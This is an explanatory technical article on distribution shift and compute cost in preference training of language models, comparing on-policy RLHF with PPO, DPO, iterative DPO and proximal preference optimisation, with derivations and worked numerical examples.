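# Distribution shift and compute cost in on-policy RLHF, iterative DPO and proximal preference optimisation

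## Preference training and the distributions it involves

Preference training is the stage of building a language model in which the model learns from judgements about which of two answers is better. It comes after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions, and developers use it for qualities such as tact or helpfulness, which people recognise more easily than they can define. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict the judgements, then train the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*. This method trains the language model directly on the judged answers, without a second model to predict the judgements. Developers can run DPO once on a fixed collection of judged answers,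 or in repeated rounds with new answers each time. Proximal methods, another family, limit how far each update moves the model from a recent copy of itself.

In all of these designs, the judgements concern particular texts, usually written by an earlier version of the model. As training changes what the model writes, those judgements become less relevant to its current output. Collecting new answers and judgements reduces this mismatch but takes more computing time and labour than reusing old ones.

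### From predicting text to comparing answers

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives the probability of that response, $\pi(y \mid x)$. Sampling from the model means drawing tokens one at a time according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different responses. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a distribution a policy, and this has become the usual name for a language model in preference training.

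Pre-training sets the model's probabilities by next-token prediction on a very large body of text. The resulting model is good at continuing text but unreliable at answering questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model that, given a question about the capital of France, continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by continuing the next-token training on good answers to a collected set of prompts. According to Lambert, the early recipe for OpenAI's InstructGPT used about ten thousand prompt-answer pairs.

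Supervised fine-tuning needs someone to write a good answer, and it treats that one answer as the target. Comparing two answers is easier for people. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline; the other advises the student to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it. A labeller marks the first as better, and the two responses and that mark form a preference pair. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that a rater who could not say whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 may still choose confidently between two answers. However, the mark does not record how much better the preferred answer was, or whether either answer was good.

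### The Bradley–Terry model and the reward model

To train on such marks one needs an assumption about where they come from. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that each response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a labeller preferring one response depends only on the difference in scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

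Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to win. A reward lead of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the labeller perceives each reward plus a random error and picks the response with the larger total. The formula follows exactly if the errors have a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like shape. The assumption allows labellers to be inconsistent, but it is strong because it rules out circular preferences, where A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

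A reward model is an attempt to recover the hidden scores. Developers take the fine-tuned language model and add a small layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response. They then train it to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-)\big)$$

averaged over the pairs, where $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the other. If the model puts the preferred response ahead by 2, the pair contributes a loss of 0.13; if it puts that response behind by 2, the loss is 2.13.

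This loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 100 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary for each prompt and, as Zhao stresses, the score is not an absolute measure of quality. For responses unlike any in the preference pairs, the score is an extrapolation.

### The objective that the methods share

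A reward alone makes a poor target, since a policy free to chase it can end up producing a handful of high-scoring oddities. The standard objective therefore subtracts a charge for moving away from a frozen reference model, usually the supervised fine-tuned model:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average reward of responses sampled from the policy. The second contains the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy is from the reference model. It is the average of the logarithm of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that are unlikely under the reference model. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and $\beta$ is the reward subtracted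 for each nat of divergence. According to Rafailov and colleagues, this penalty keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate and preserves variety in the responses.

This objective has an exact solution. Writing both terms as one average over the policy's own responses gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

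The denominator is almost a probability distribution; it only fails to sum to one. Let $Z(x)$ be its sum over all responses, and divide by it. The objective becomes $\beta \log Z(x)$, which the policy cannot affect, minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the policy and

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. It multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e$ raised to the reward divided by $\beta$, then rescales the results to sum to one.

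Suppose a prompt has just two possible responses, A and B, each with probability one half under the reference model, and let A have reward 1 and B reward 0. With $\beta = 1$ the weights are $0.5 \times e \approx 1.359$ for A and $0.5$ for B. Dividing by their sum, 1.859, gives A a probability of 0.731 and B 0.269. This policy earns an average reward of 0.731, pays 0.111 for its divergence and nets 0.620. A policy that stayed at the reference would net 0.5. One that always answered A would earn the full reward of 1, pay $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ and net only 0.307. The choice of $\beta$ decides how far to go:

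| $\beta$ | Probability of A | Probability of B | Divergence from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.328 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.693 |

The reference model's probabilities matter as much as the reward. If the model gave A only a 1% chance, the same reward and $\beta = 1$ would raise it to 2.7%.

$\pi^*$ cannot be computed this way for a real language model, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. RLHF approximates it by sampling responses, scoring them with the reward model and adjusting the policy. DPO rearranges the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy's probabilities, then fits those probabilities to the preference pairs. $Z(x)$ cancels because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. The two methods aim for the same solution but differ in which responses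 they use to reach it.

### Four distributions

Four distributions over responses matter during training:

- The labelled-data distribution, $\mu$, produced the responses that labellers compared.
- The sampling distribution, $\pi_{\mathrm{samp}}$, produced the responses on which the policy is training at the moment.
- The reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is the fixed point from which the objective measures departure.
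- The current policy, $\pi_\theta$, is the language model as it stands after the latest update.

In the textbook RLHF pipeline, all four distributions start out the same. The supervised fine-tuned model generates the responses for comparison, serves as the reference, and provides the policy's starting weights, so it also generates the first training samples. The first update changes the current policy but not the other three distributions. After that, designs differ largely in which of those three they update to follow the policy.

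Distribution shift is a mismatch between two distributions in this list, and the term is ambiguous unless both are named. A gap between $\mu$ and $\pi_\theta$ affects the judgements of responses. Zhao defines a reward model's generalisation gap as the difference between its accuracy on the kind of responses that labellers compared and its accuracy on those of the optimised policy. A gap between $\pi_{\mathrm{samp}}$ and $\pi_\theta$ affects the update, which then adjusts the probabilities of responses that the policy may no longer generate. An RLHF run that draws new samples at every step has almost no gap between $\pi_{\mathrm{samp}}$ and $\pi_\theta$, but may have a wide one between $\mu$ and $\pi_\theta$.

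The distance between $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\pi_\theta$ is different because some of it is intended. The optimum $\pi^*$ differs from the reference wherever rewards differ, so a policy that had not moved would have learned nothing. Developers also often run DPO on public preference data with responses generated by another model, in which case $\mu$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ differ before training begins. Rafailov and colleagues suggest first training the reference model on the preferred responses in the dataset to bring the two closer.

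### On-policy, off-policy and online

Responses are on-policy if they come from the current policy, and off-policy if they come from an older version of it, another model or people. Under this strict definition, a response is on-policy only until the next update. Lambert notes that work on preference tuning also uses "on-policy" more loosely, to include responses from the same edition of the model, such as the instruction-tuned checkpoint before any preference training. A DPO run on the model's own initial responses is therefore on-policy throughout in the looser sense, but off-policy after the first update in the strict sense.

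Whether a method is online is separate from whether it is on-policy. An offline method uses a dataset completed before training, while an online method gathers new data during training. Collecting new labels on another model's responses during training would therefore be online but off-policy. Iterative DPO is only partly online because it collects data in batches after each model update, as Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in a footnote in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. In each round of the version they analyse, the policy generates two responses to each prompt in a batch, an annotator picks the better one, and the algorithm finds the policy that best fits the whole batch under the DPO loss. That policy then generates the responses for the next round. In practice, the fitting takes many small updates, so the responses are strictly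 on-policy at the start of a round but drift off-policy before it ends.

### Coverage

Distribution shift is a difference between two distributions, while coverage is how well the sampled responses represent those that the target policy, the one we hope to reach, would give. For example, a prompt about a minor burn might have two possible responses, one recommending cool water and the other butter, and a target policy that recommends water 90% of the time. A dataset split evenly between them differs considerably from the target distribution but covers it well, because both responses appear often enough for labellers to compare them. If only 1% of the data recommends water, a hundred samples have a 37% chance of containing no such response. If none of the data recommends it, collecting more samples or labels from the same source will provide no direct information about that response.

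In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) measure this as the largest ratio, over all responses, of a response's probability under the policy of interest to its probability under the data. In the burn example, this ratio is 1.8 for the balanced data, 90 for the lopsided data and infinite when water never appears. Their global coverage condition requires a ceiling on the ratio for every possible policy, while a weaker, local condition requires one only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model.

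A small KL divergence does not guarantee a small ratio, as Song and colleagues also note. In the two-response example above, $\beta = 1$ moved the policy 0.11 nats and made no response more than 1.5 times as likely as before. A policy moves about the same distance if it makes one response 100,000 times as likely, raising its probability from one in ten million to one in a hundred, and scales the others down evenly.

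Counting exact responses is a strict standard for language, because two good answers may not share a sentence. Kim and colleagues instead use features, which are numerical descriptions of a prompt and its response. They say a sampler covers the target well if its responses vary about as much as the target's, or more, in every direction of feature space. A sampler can then cover an answer it would never write word for word, as long as its other answers differ from one another in the same respects.

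### Two proximal methods with similar names

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, and for years it was the usual method for the reinforcement learning step of RLHF. PPO generates training samples with a recent copy of the policy, called the snapshot, and then updates the policy several times on those samples. To limit these updates, it computes the ratio of each token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the snapshot. PPO clips this ratio, which removes the incentive to push it outside a narrow range around one (*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, 2026).

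Proximal Preference Optimization (P²O) trains on fixed preference pairs, with no reward model and no sampling during training. *Proximal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds PPO's clipped ratio into the DPO loss and computes the ratio for whole responses. Like PPO, P²O keeps a snapshot of the policy, which it replaces each time it draws a new mini-batch of stored pairs. PPO samples its responses from the snapshot, but P²O's stored responses come from elsewhere, and its snapshot is used only to measure how far the policy has just moved. The reference model is still the baseline for movement over the whole of training. The similarly named *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) presents a separate loss, abbreviated PRO, derived from an analysis of DPO.

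The designs compare as follows in where their data come from:

| Design | Who produces the samples | Who labels them | How often they are new |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy RLHF, pairs for the reward model | Usually the supervised fine-tuned model | People, or an AI judge | Once, before the policy trains |
| On-policy RLHF, training samples | The current policy or its latest snapshot | The reward model | Every batch |
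| DPO, run once | The supervised fine-tuned model, or whatever wrote a public dataset | People, or an AI judge | Never |
| Iterative DPO | The policy as it stands when the round opens | People, a reward model or an AI judge | Every round |
| P²O | Whatever wrote the stored pairs | Whoever labelled the stored pairs | Never; only the snapshot changes |

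## The case for sampling from the current model throughout training

In on-policy RLHF, the current policy generates a batch of responses and the reward model scores them. After a few updates on that batch, the system discards it and samples a new one from the updated policy.

### One step of the loop

A PPO step begins with a batch of prompts, which need no model answers or labels. The policy at the start of the step, called the snapshot, samples a response to each prompt, and the system records the probability the snapshot assigned to each sampled token.

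The reward model then gives each finished response a single score, which PPO credits to the last token. PPO applies the KL penalty to every token, subtracting $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the token's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. For example, suppose a response about a minor burn reaches "hold it under" and the policy samples "cool", which has a probability of 0.30 under the policy and 0.10 under the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is $0.1 \times \log 3 \approx 0.11$. A token that is less likely under the policy than under the reference model gets a small bonus instead. Averaged over responses sampled from the policy, the total penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence.

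If the finished response scores 2.0 and the later tokens incur no net penalty, the reward from "cool" onwards is 1.89. This doesn't show whether "cool" was a good choice, because most responses to the prompt may score well. PPO therefore trains a value model, usually another copy of the language model, to predict the remaining reward at each point in a response. A token's advantage is the reward from that token onwards minus the value model's prediction just before it. If the value model predicted 1.39 just before "cool", the token's advantage is 0.50. Most implementations blend the observed reward with the value model's later predictions to make the advantage estimate less noisy.

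The update makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. This rule comes from the gradient of the average reward, which is the direction in which a small change to the model's weights $\theta$ raises that average fastest. If $R(x,y)$ is the reward after the penalty, then

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

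The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own responses, so a batch of samples from the policy gives an unbiased estimate of it. The logarithm of a response's probability is a sum over its tokens, which lets PPO weight each token by its own advantage instead of by $R$. Subtracting the value model's prediction reduces the noise in the update without changing its average.

Critic-free variants such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) do not use a value model. They compare each response's reward with the average reward for a group of responses to the same prompt, but they still sample those responses from the policy.

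### The clipped objective

Sampling is slow, so PPO usually takes several updates from each batch. It splits the batch into minibatches, makes one update on each, and may go through the whole batch more than once. According to Lambert, one to four updates per batch is common. After the first, the policy is no longer the model that wrote the responses. PPO corrects for this with the probability ratio between the policy and its snapshot:

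$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the response up to that point. Multiplying the advantage by this ratio gives more weight to tokens that the policy would now choose more often. This is importance sampling, a general way to estimate an average under one distribution with samples from another. Without a limit, however, a few updates on the same batch could move the policy a long way on the strength of a few samples. PPO therefore maximises the average over tokens of

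$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big),$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. A typical value of $\varepsilon$ is 0.2.

"Cool" had a probability of 0.30 under the snapshot. The table shows what the objective does as that probability changes, first with the advantage of 0.5 and then with an advantage of −0.5, as if the response had turned out badly:

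| Probability now | Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Objective | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | Raises its probability |
| 0.39 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 | None |
| 0.21 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 | Raises its probability |
| 0.21 | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.35 | −0.40 | −0.40 | None |
| 0.39 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −0.65 | −0.60 | −0.65 | Lowers its probability |

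The objective stops rewarding a change once the token's probability has moved more than 20% in the desired direction. If updates on other tokens have pushed the probability the wrong way, as in the third and fifth rows, the objective still corrects it, because it takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that this minimum makes the objective a pessimistic bound on the unclipped one. A token's probability can change by more than 20% despite clipping, because updates on other tokens also affect it.

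The snapshot is at most one batch old, so a policy can still move far from the fixed reference model in small steps that each stay within the clipping range. Only the KL penalty discourages this movement.

### Why the current policy should write the samples

The main argument for sampling from the current model is that it trains the model on the mistakes it is making now. Suppose that partway through training, a policy starts to open its answers by praising the question. The supervised fine-tuned model never did this, so no stored preference pair contains an example of it. In on-policy training, the next batch includes some responses that open with praise and some that do not. If the reward model gives the ones with praise lower scores, the update makes the habit rarer. Once the habit is gone, it no longer appears in the samples, and training uses no more compute on it. A fixed dataset keeps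 the same mix of mistakes throughout, including those the policy no longer makes.

*Regularized Score Centering* (Bai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason, which is that the value of a token depends on what the model writes after it. "There are three exceptions" is a good way to begin an answer for a writer who knows all three. If the samples come from such a writer, the opening earns a high advantage and the policy learns to produce it, but a weaker policy may then have to invent the third exception. The probability ratio does not solve this, because it reweights the token but leaves the rest of the response as the other writer wrote it. When the policy writes its own samples, the advantage reflects how the policy itself continues.

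Bai and colleagues also describe a bias that arises when the samples come from another distribution and the update does not fully correct for the difference. For example, two equally good tokens might each have a probability of one half under the policy, and both have an advantage of 1 because the value model underestimates the reward. In the policy's own samples they appear equally often, so their effects on the update cancel. If the samples came from an older policy that produced the first token 60% of the time, the update would make that token more likely even though it is no better. More samples from the older policy would not remove this bias.

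Responses sampled during training need new judgements to be useful, but asking people to compare the responses in every batch would be too slow. A reward model makes the design practical by scoring them instead. In the pipeline that Zeng and colleagues describe, the policy trains on a separate set of prompts for which nobody has written or labelled an answer. A reward model trained on labellers' preference for polite emails over curt ones can give a high score to a polite complaint to a landlord, even if no labeller has read anything like it. One round of labelling can therefore provide scores for as many responses as the policy can generate. For those who favour this design, this ability to generalise justifies training a reward model. Their argument weakens as the policy moves away from the responses that labellers compared, because the reward model then generalises less reliably.

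### Where shift remains

Training that practitioners call on-policy still contains several mismatches. The largest usually affects the reward model, which developers typically fit once, to older responses. As the policy changes, its responses become less like that data, even when they are freshly sampled. A limit on response length can add to the mismatch. Lambert describes runs in which the limit regularly cuts answers short, producing text unlike the reward model's training data and making its scores unpredictable. The usual remedy is to score only responses that the policy finishes within the limit and penalise the rest.

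Reusing each batch creates a smaller gap. If PPO divides a batch into four minibatches, the first update uses responses from the current policy, but the fourth uses responses from the policy three updates earlier. By the end of a second pass, the delay reaches seven updates. The probability ratio corrects for the change in each token's probability, but not for the change in how the policy would have begun or continued the response. Developers can close this gap by taking only one update per batch. The ratio is then always 1 and clipping has no effect, but the policy must generate new samples for every update.

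Asynchronous systems add further delay between generating a response and training on it. In the simple form of the loop, the processors that train the model wait while others generate responses, and vice versa. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) surveys 16 open-source libraries designed to run generation and training at the same time on separate groups of processors. Some generate one batch while training on the previous one, so the samples are one batch old. Others hold several batches in a queue. One library, PipelineRL, loads new weights between tokens without stopping generation, so the beginning and end of a single response can come from different versions of the policy. The amount of delay that training can tolerate depends on the method and the task.

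The software that runs the model causes one last mismatch, which remains even if the system generates every response with the latest weights and uses each response for a single update.

### The mismatch between inference engine and trainer

Large training systems generally use two programs to run the same model. An inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, generates responses quickly, and a trainer, such as FSDP or Megatron, computes the updates. Both load the same weights and should assign the same probability to every token, but in practice the probabilities differ. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found tokens that had a probability of 1 in vLLM and 0 in FSDP. The policy that generates the samples is therefore slightly different from the one being trained.

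The differences begin with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, while subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Inference engines and trainers add in different orders, and an engine may change its order with the number of requests it is processing. The usual number format, BF16, makes the errors larger because it keeps so few digits that the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.008.

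Mixture-of-experts models magnify these errors. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. When two experts are nearly tied, a rounding error can decide which one processes the token. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, by generating answers to 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, about 20 million tokens, and computing the probabilities of the same tokens in Megatron. For 94% of tokens, the router chose different experts in the two programs in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the two programs' output distributions was about 0.0015 nats per token, compared with 0.0006 for Qwen3-8B, a dense model, which has no router.

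The per-token values are small, but KL divergence adds up over a response. At 0.0015 nats per token, an answer of nearly 10,000 tokens, the average length here, accumulates about 15 nats. A 300-token chat reply would accumulate about half a nat. Most research on this mismatch concerns long solutions to mathematics problems, which a program can check without a reward model. Preference training on short replies uses the same software but is probably less affected by the mismatch.

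*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduced VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities exactly match the trainer's, to measure how much damage the mismatch does by itself. The experiment compared VeXact with vLLM in training Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics, using REINFORCE with one update per batch to rule out any shift from reusing samples. With vLLM, the training reward rose to 0.574, then fell to 0.255 after step 280. With VeXact, it reached 0.753 and training remained stable. Accuracy on a separate set of competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067 with vLLM and reached 0.534 with VeXact. Since the engine was the only difference between the runs, this is strong evidence that the mismatch alone can ruin training.

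PPO's clipping does not prevent this. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate two ratios whose product compares the policy being trained with the one that produced the sample:

$$\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{train}}_{\theta}(y_t)}{\pi^{\mathrm{infer}}_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t)} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{train}}_{\theta}(y_t)}{\pi^{\mathrm{train}}_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t)}}_{\text{change from updates}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{train}}_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t)}{\pi^{\mathrm{infer}}_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t)}}_{\text{mismatch}}.$$

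Suppose the inference engine sampled "cool" with a probability of 0.25, while the trainer calculated 0.30 with the same weights. After an update, the trainer's figure rises to 0.33. The ratio from the update is 1.1, the ratio from the mismatch is 1.2, and their product is 1.32. If PPO takes the snapshot's probabilities from the trainer, it clips only the update ratio and ignores the mismatch. If it takes them from the inference engine, the ratio starts at 1.2 before any update, which is the upper limit of the clipping range when $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. The VeXact experiments tested both options with GRPO on a small dense model. Training collapsed completely with the trainer's probabilities, and the reward fell to about 0.4 with the engine's. With VeXact, the reward stayed near 0.93.

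One remedy, also a form of importance sampling, is to multiply each token's update by the mismatch ratio. But a few tokens have enormous ratios and can dominate the update, so truncated importance sampling caps the ratio, often at 2. This adds some bias but reduces noise. Yu and colleagues found that a single cap mainly affects tokens the model is uncertain about. For example, if a token's odds differ by a factor of two between the two programs, the ratio is 1.5 when the trainer's probability is 0.5, but only 1.01 when it is 0.99. Their cap tightens as the model becomes more confident, and gave the best average accuracy of the methods they compared on three mixture-of-experts models.

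Other researchers try to remove the mismatch at its source. Ma and colleagues record which experts the inference engine used and make the trainer use the same ones, which halved the divergence in their mixture-of-experts model. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* fixes the order of additions within and across processors, which reduces the divergence between vLLM and FSDP to zero. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, switched from BF16 to FP16, which takes up the same amount of memory and stores numbers about eight times more precisely but has a narrower range. In their measurements on whole responses, the mismatch was about 24 times smaller with FP16.

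Qi and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound algorithm should score close to 100%. GRPO in BF16 peaked at 73% in one training framework and 84% in another before getting worse. In FP16, a basic policy-gradient method with no clipping reached 99%. The best corrected method in BF16 remained stable but reached only 95%. They attribute part of the remaining gap to deployment, because reweighting improves the model as the trainer computes it, but users receive the model as the inference engine computes it.

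*Beyond Precision* (2026) disputes the view that the mismatch is mainly a problem of number formats. It describes the mismatch as growing during training along with the noise in the updates, and controls it by adjusting the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, when responses suddenly become longer. The two accounts are compatible if rounding causes the mismatch and unstable training enlarges it. Qi and colleagues also saw the mismatch grow before their runs collapsed. But changing the learning rate affects every part of training, so its success is weaker evidence about the cause than the VeXact comparison, which changed only the inference engine.

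## The case for training on a fixed set of preference pairs

DPO starts from the same objective as on-policy RLHF but turns it into a loss on stored preference pairs, so training works much like supervised fine-tuning.

### Deriving the DPO loss

Under the shared objective, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by the normalising constant $Z(x)$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

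$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The first term is how much the best policy raises or lowers a response's probability. The second depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one response's reward from the other's:

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)\,/\,\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}.$$

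Applying $\sigma$ to this difference gives the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$. DPO puts the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the unknown $\pi^*$, then makes the recorded judgements as probable as possible. That means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

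averaged over the pairs. This is the reward-model loss with $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, known as the implicit reward, in place of the reward model's score. The gap between the two implicit rewards is the margin.

In the earlier example, the best policy at $\beta = 1$ changed the probabilities of responses A and B from 0.5 each to 0.731 and 0.269. Their implicit rewards are therefore $\log(0.731/0.5) = 0.38$ and $\log(0.269/0.5) = -0.62$. The margin between them is 1, the same as the original difference in reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, implicit rewards can represent any preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model, so in principle DPO loses nothing by omitting a separate reward model.

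Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so every margin is zero and the sigmoid is 0.5. The sigmoid is 0.12 for a pair with a margin of 2, and 0.88 for a pair with a margin of −2, which the policy ranks in the wrong order. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the policy still ranks incorrectly. In the DPO experiments, removing this weighting could make the model degenerate.

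### What a fixed dataset offers

PPO usually runs four models during training: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, and it doesn't have to generate text during training. Because the preference pairs and the reference model never change, developers can compute the reference probabilities once, before training starts.

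Advocates also argue that DPO avoids a source of noise in PPO. Rafailov and colleagues show that subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from each reward would make PPO's updates steadier without changing the best policy. PPO cannot compute this term, so it trains a value model to provide a substitute, and that model can be hard to train. DPO does not need to estimate the term because it cancels out of the loss.

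A developer can also reuse the same pairs to try several values of $\beta$, or to train a different model later. In one of the original experiments, researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset of 170,000 dialogues, even though the responses came from an unidentified language model.

The 2023 experiments with DPO made a strong first case for training on a fixed set of preference pairs. On summarising Reddit posts with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 61% of the time according to GPT-4, compared with 57% for PPO at its best sampling temperature. Human judges preferred DPO's summary to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with human-written summaries and PPO won 26%. On writing positive film reviews, a task with a known reward, DPO earned more reward than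 PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward.

The models were small, and the test on news articles covered a change in prompts, not a change in the policy's own responses. Rafailov and colleagues also saw a slight decline late in one of their runs and asked whether it was over-optimisation. The form of the loss is a reason to expect trouble if training goes on long enough.

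### What the pairs leave undetermined

For each pair, the DPO loss depends on the policy only through the ratio of the two responses' probabilities.

Suppose the dataset has one pair about minor burns, in which a labeller preferred cool water to butter. The reference model recommends water 40% of the time, butter 40% and ice 20%. Ice can damage the skin, but no pair mentions it. Suppose also that the model tells these answers apart by a single internal feature, coldness, with a value of 0 for butter, 1 for water and 2 for ice. Raising the weight on coldness by $k$ multiplies the three probabilities by 1, $e^k$ and $e^{2k}$, before rescaling. With $\beta = 1$, the margin between water and butter is then exactly $k$:

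| Margin | Water (preferred) | Butter (rejected) | Ice (unlabelled) | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.367 | 0.135 | 0.498 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 0.207 | 0.028 | 0.765 | 0.127 |
| 3 | 0.090 | 0.004 | 0.905 | 0.049 |

The loss improves at every step, even as the probability of the preferred answer falls by more than three quarters. The two labelled responses together account for 80% of the policy's output probability at the start and less than 10% by the last row. This is within-round shift, in which training on a fixed dataset moves the policy away from the responses in that dataset.

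A policy that recommended water 76.2% of the time, butter 3.8% and ice 20% would have the same margin of 3 and the same loss as the policy in the last row, which recommends ice. The RLHF objective does distinguish the two, because the last row's policy is 1.21 nats from the reference model and the other is only 0.40, which makes the KL penalty three times as large for the policy that recommends ice. An on-policy run would also sample the ice answer and send it to the reward model. DPO could get the same information from one more pair comparing ice with water, since two ratios and the requirement that probabilities sum to one fix all three values. Real prompts have vast numbers of possible responses, so some will always lack such a link to the labelled ones, and the model's internal features determine how their probabilities change.

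### Why preferred responses lose probability

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this fall likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They produced it in a setting almost as simple as the burn example, training each model with DPO on one prompt with single-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability. The displacement isn't always harmful. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to other spellings of the same word.

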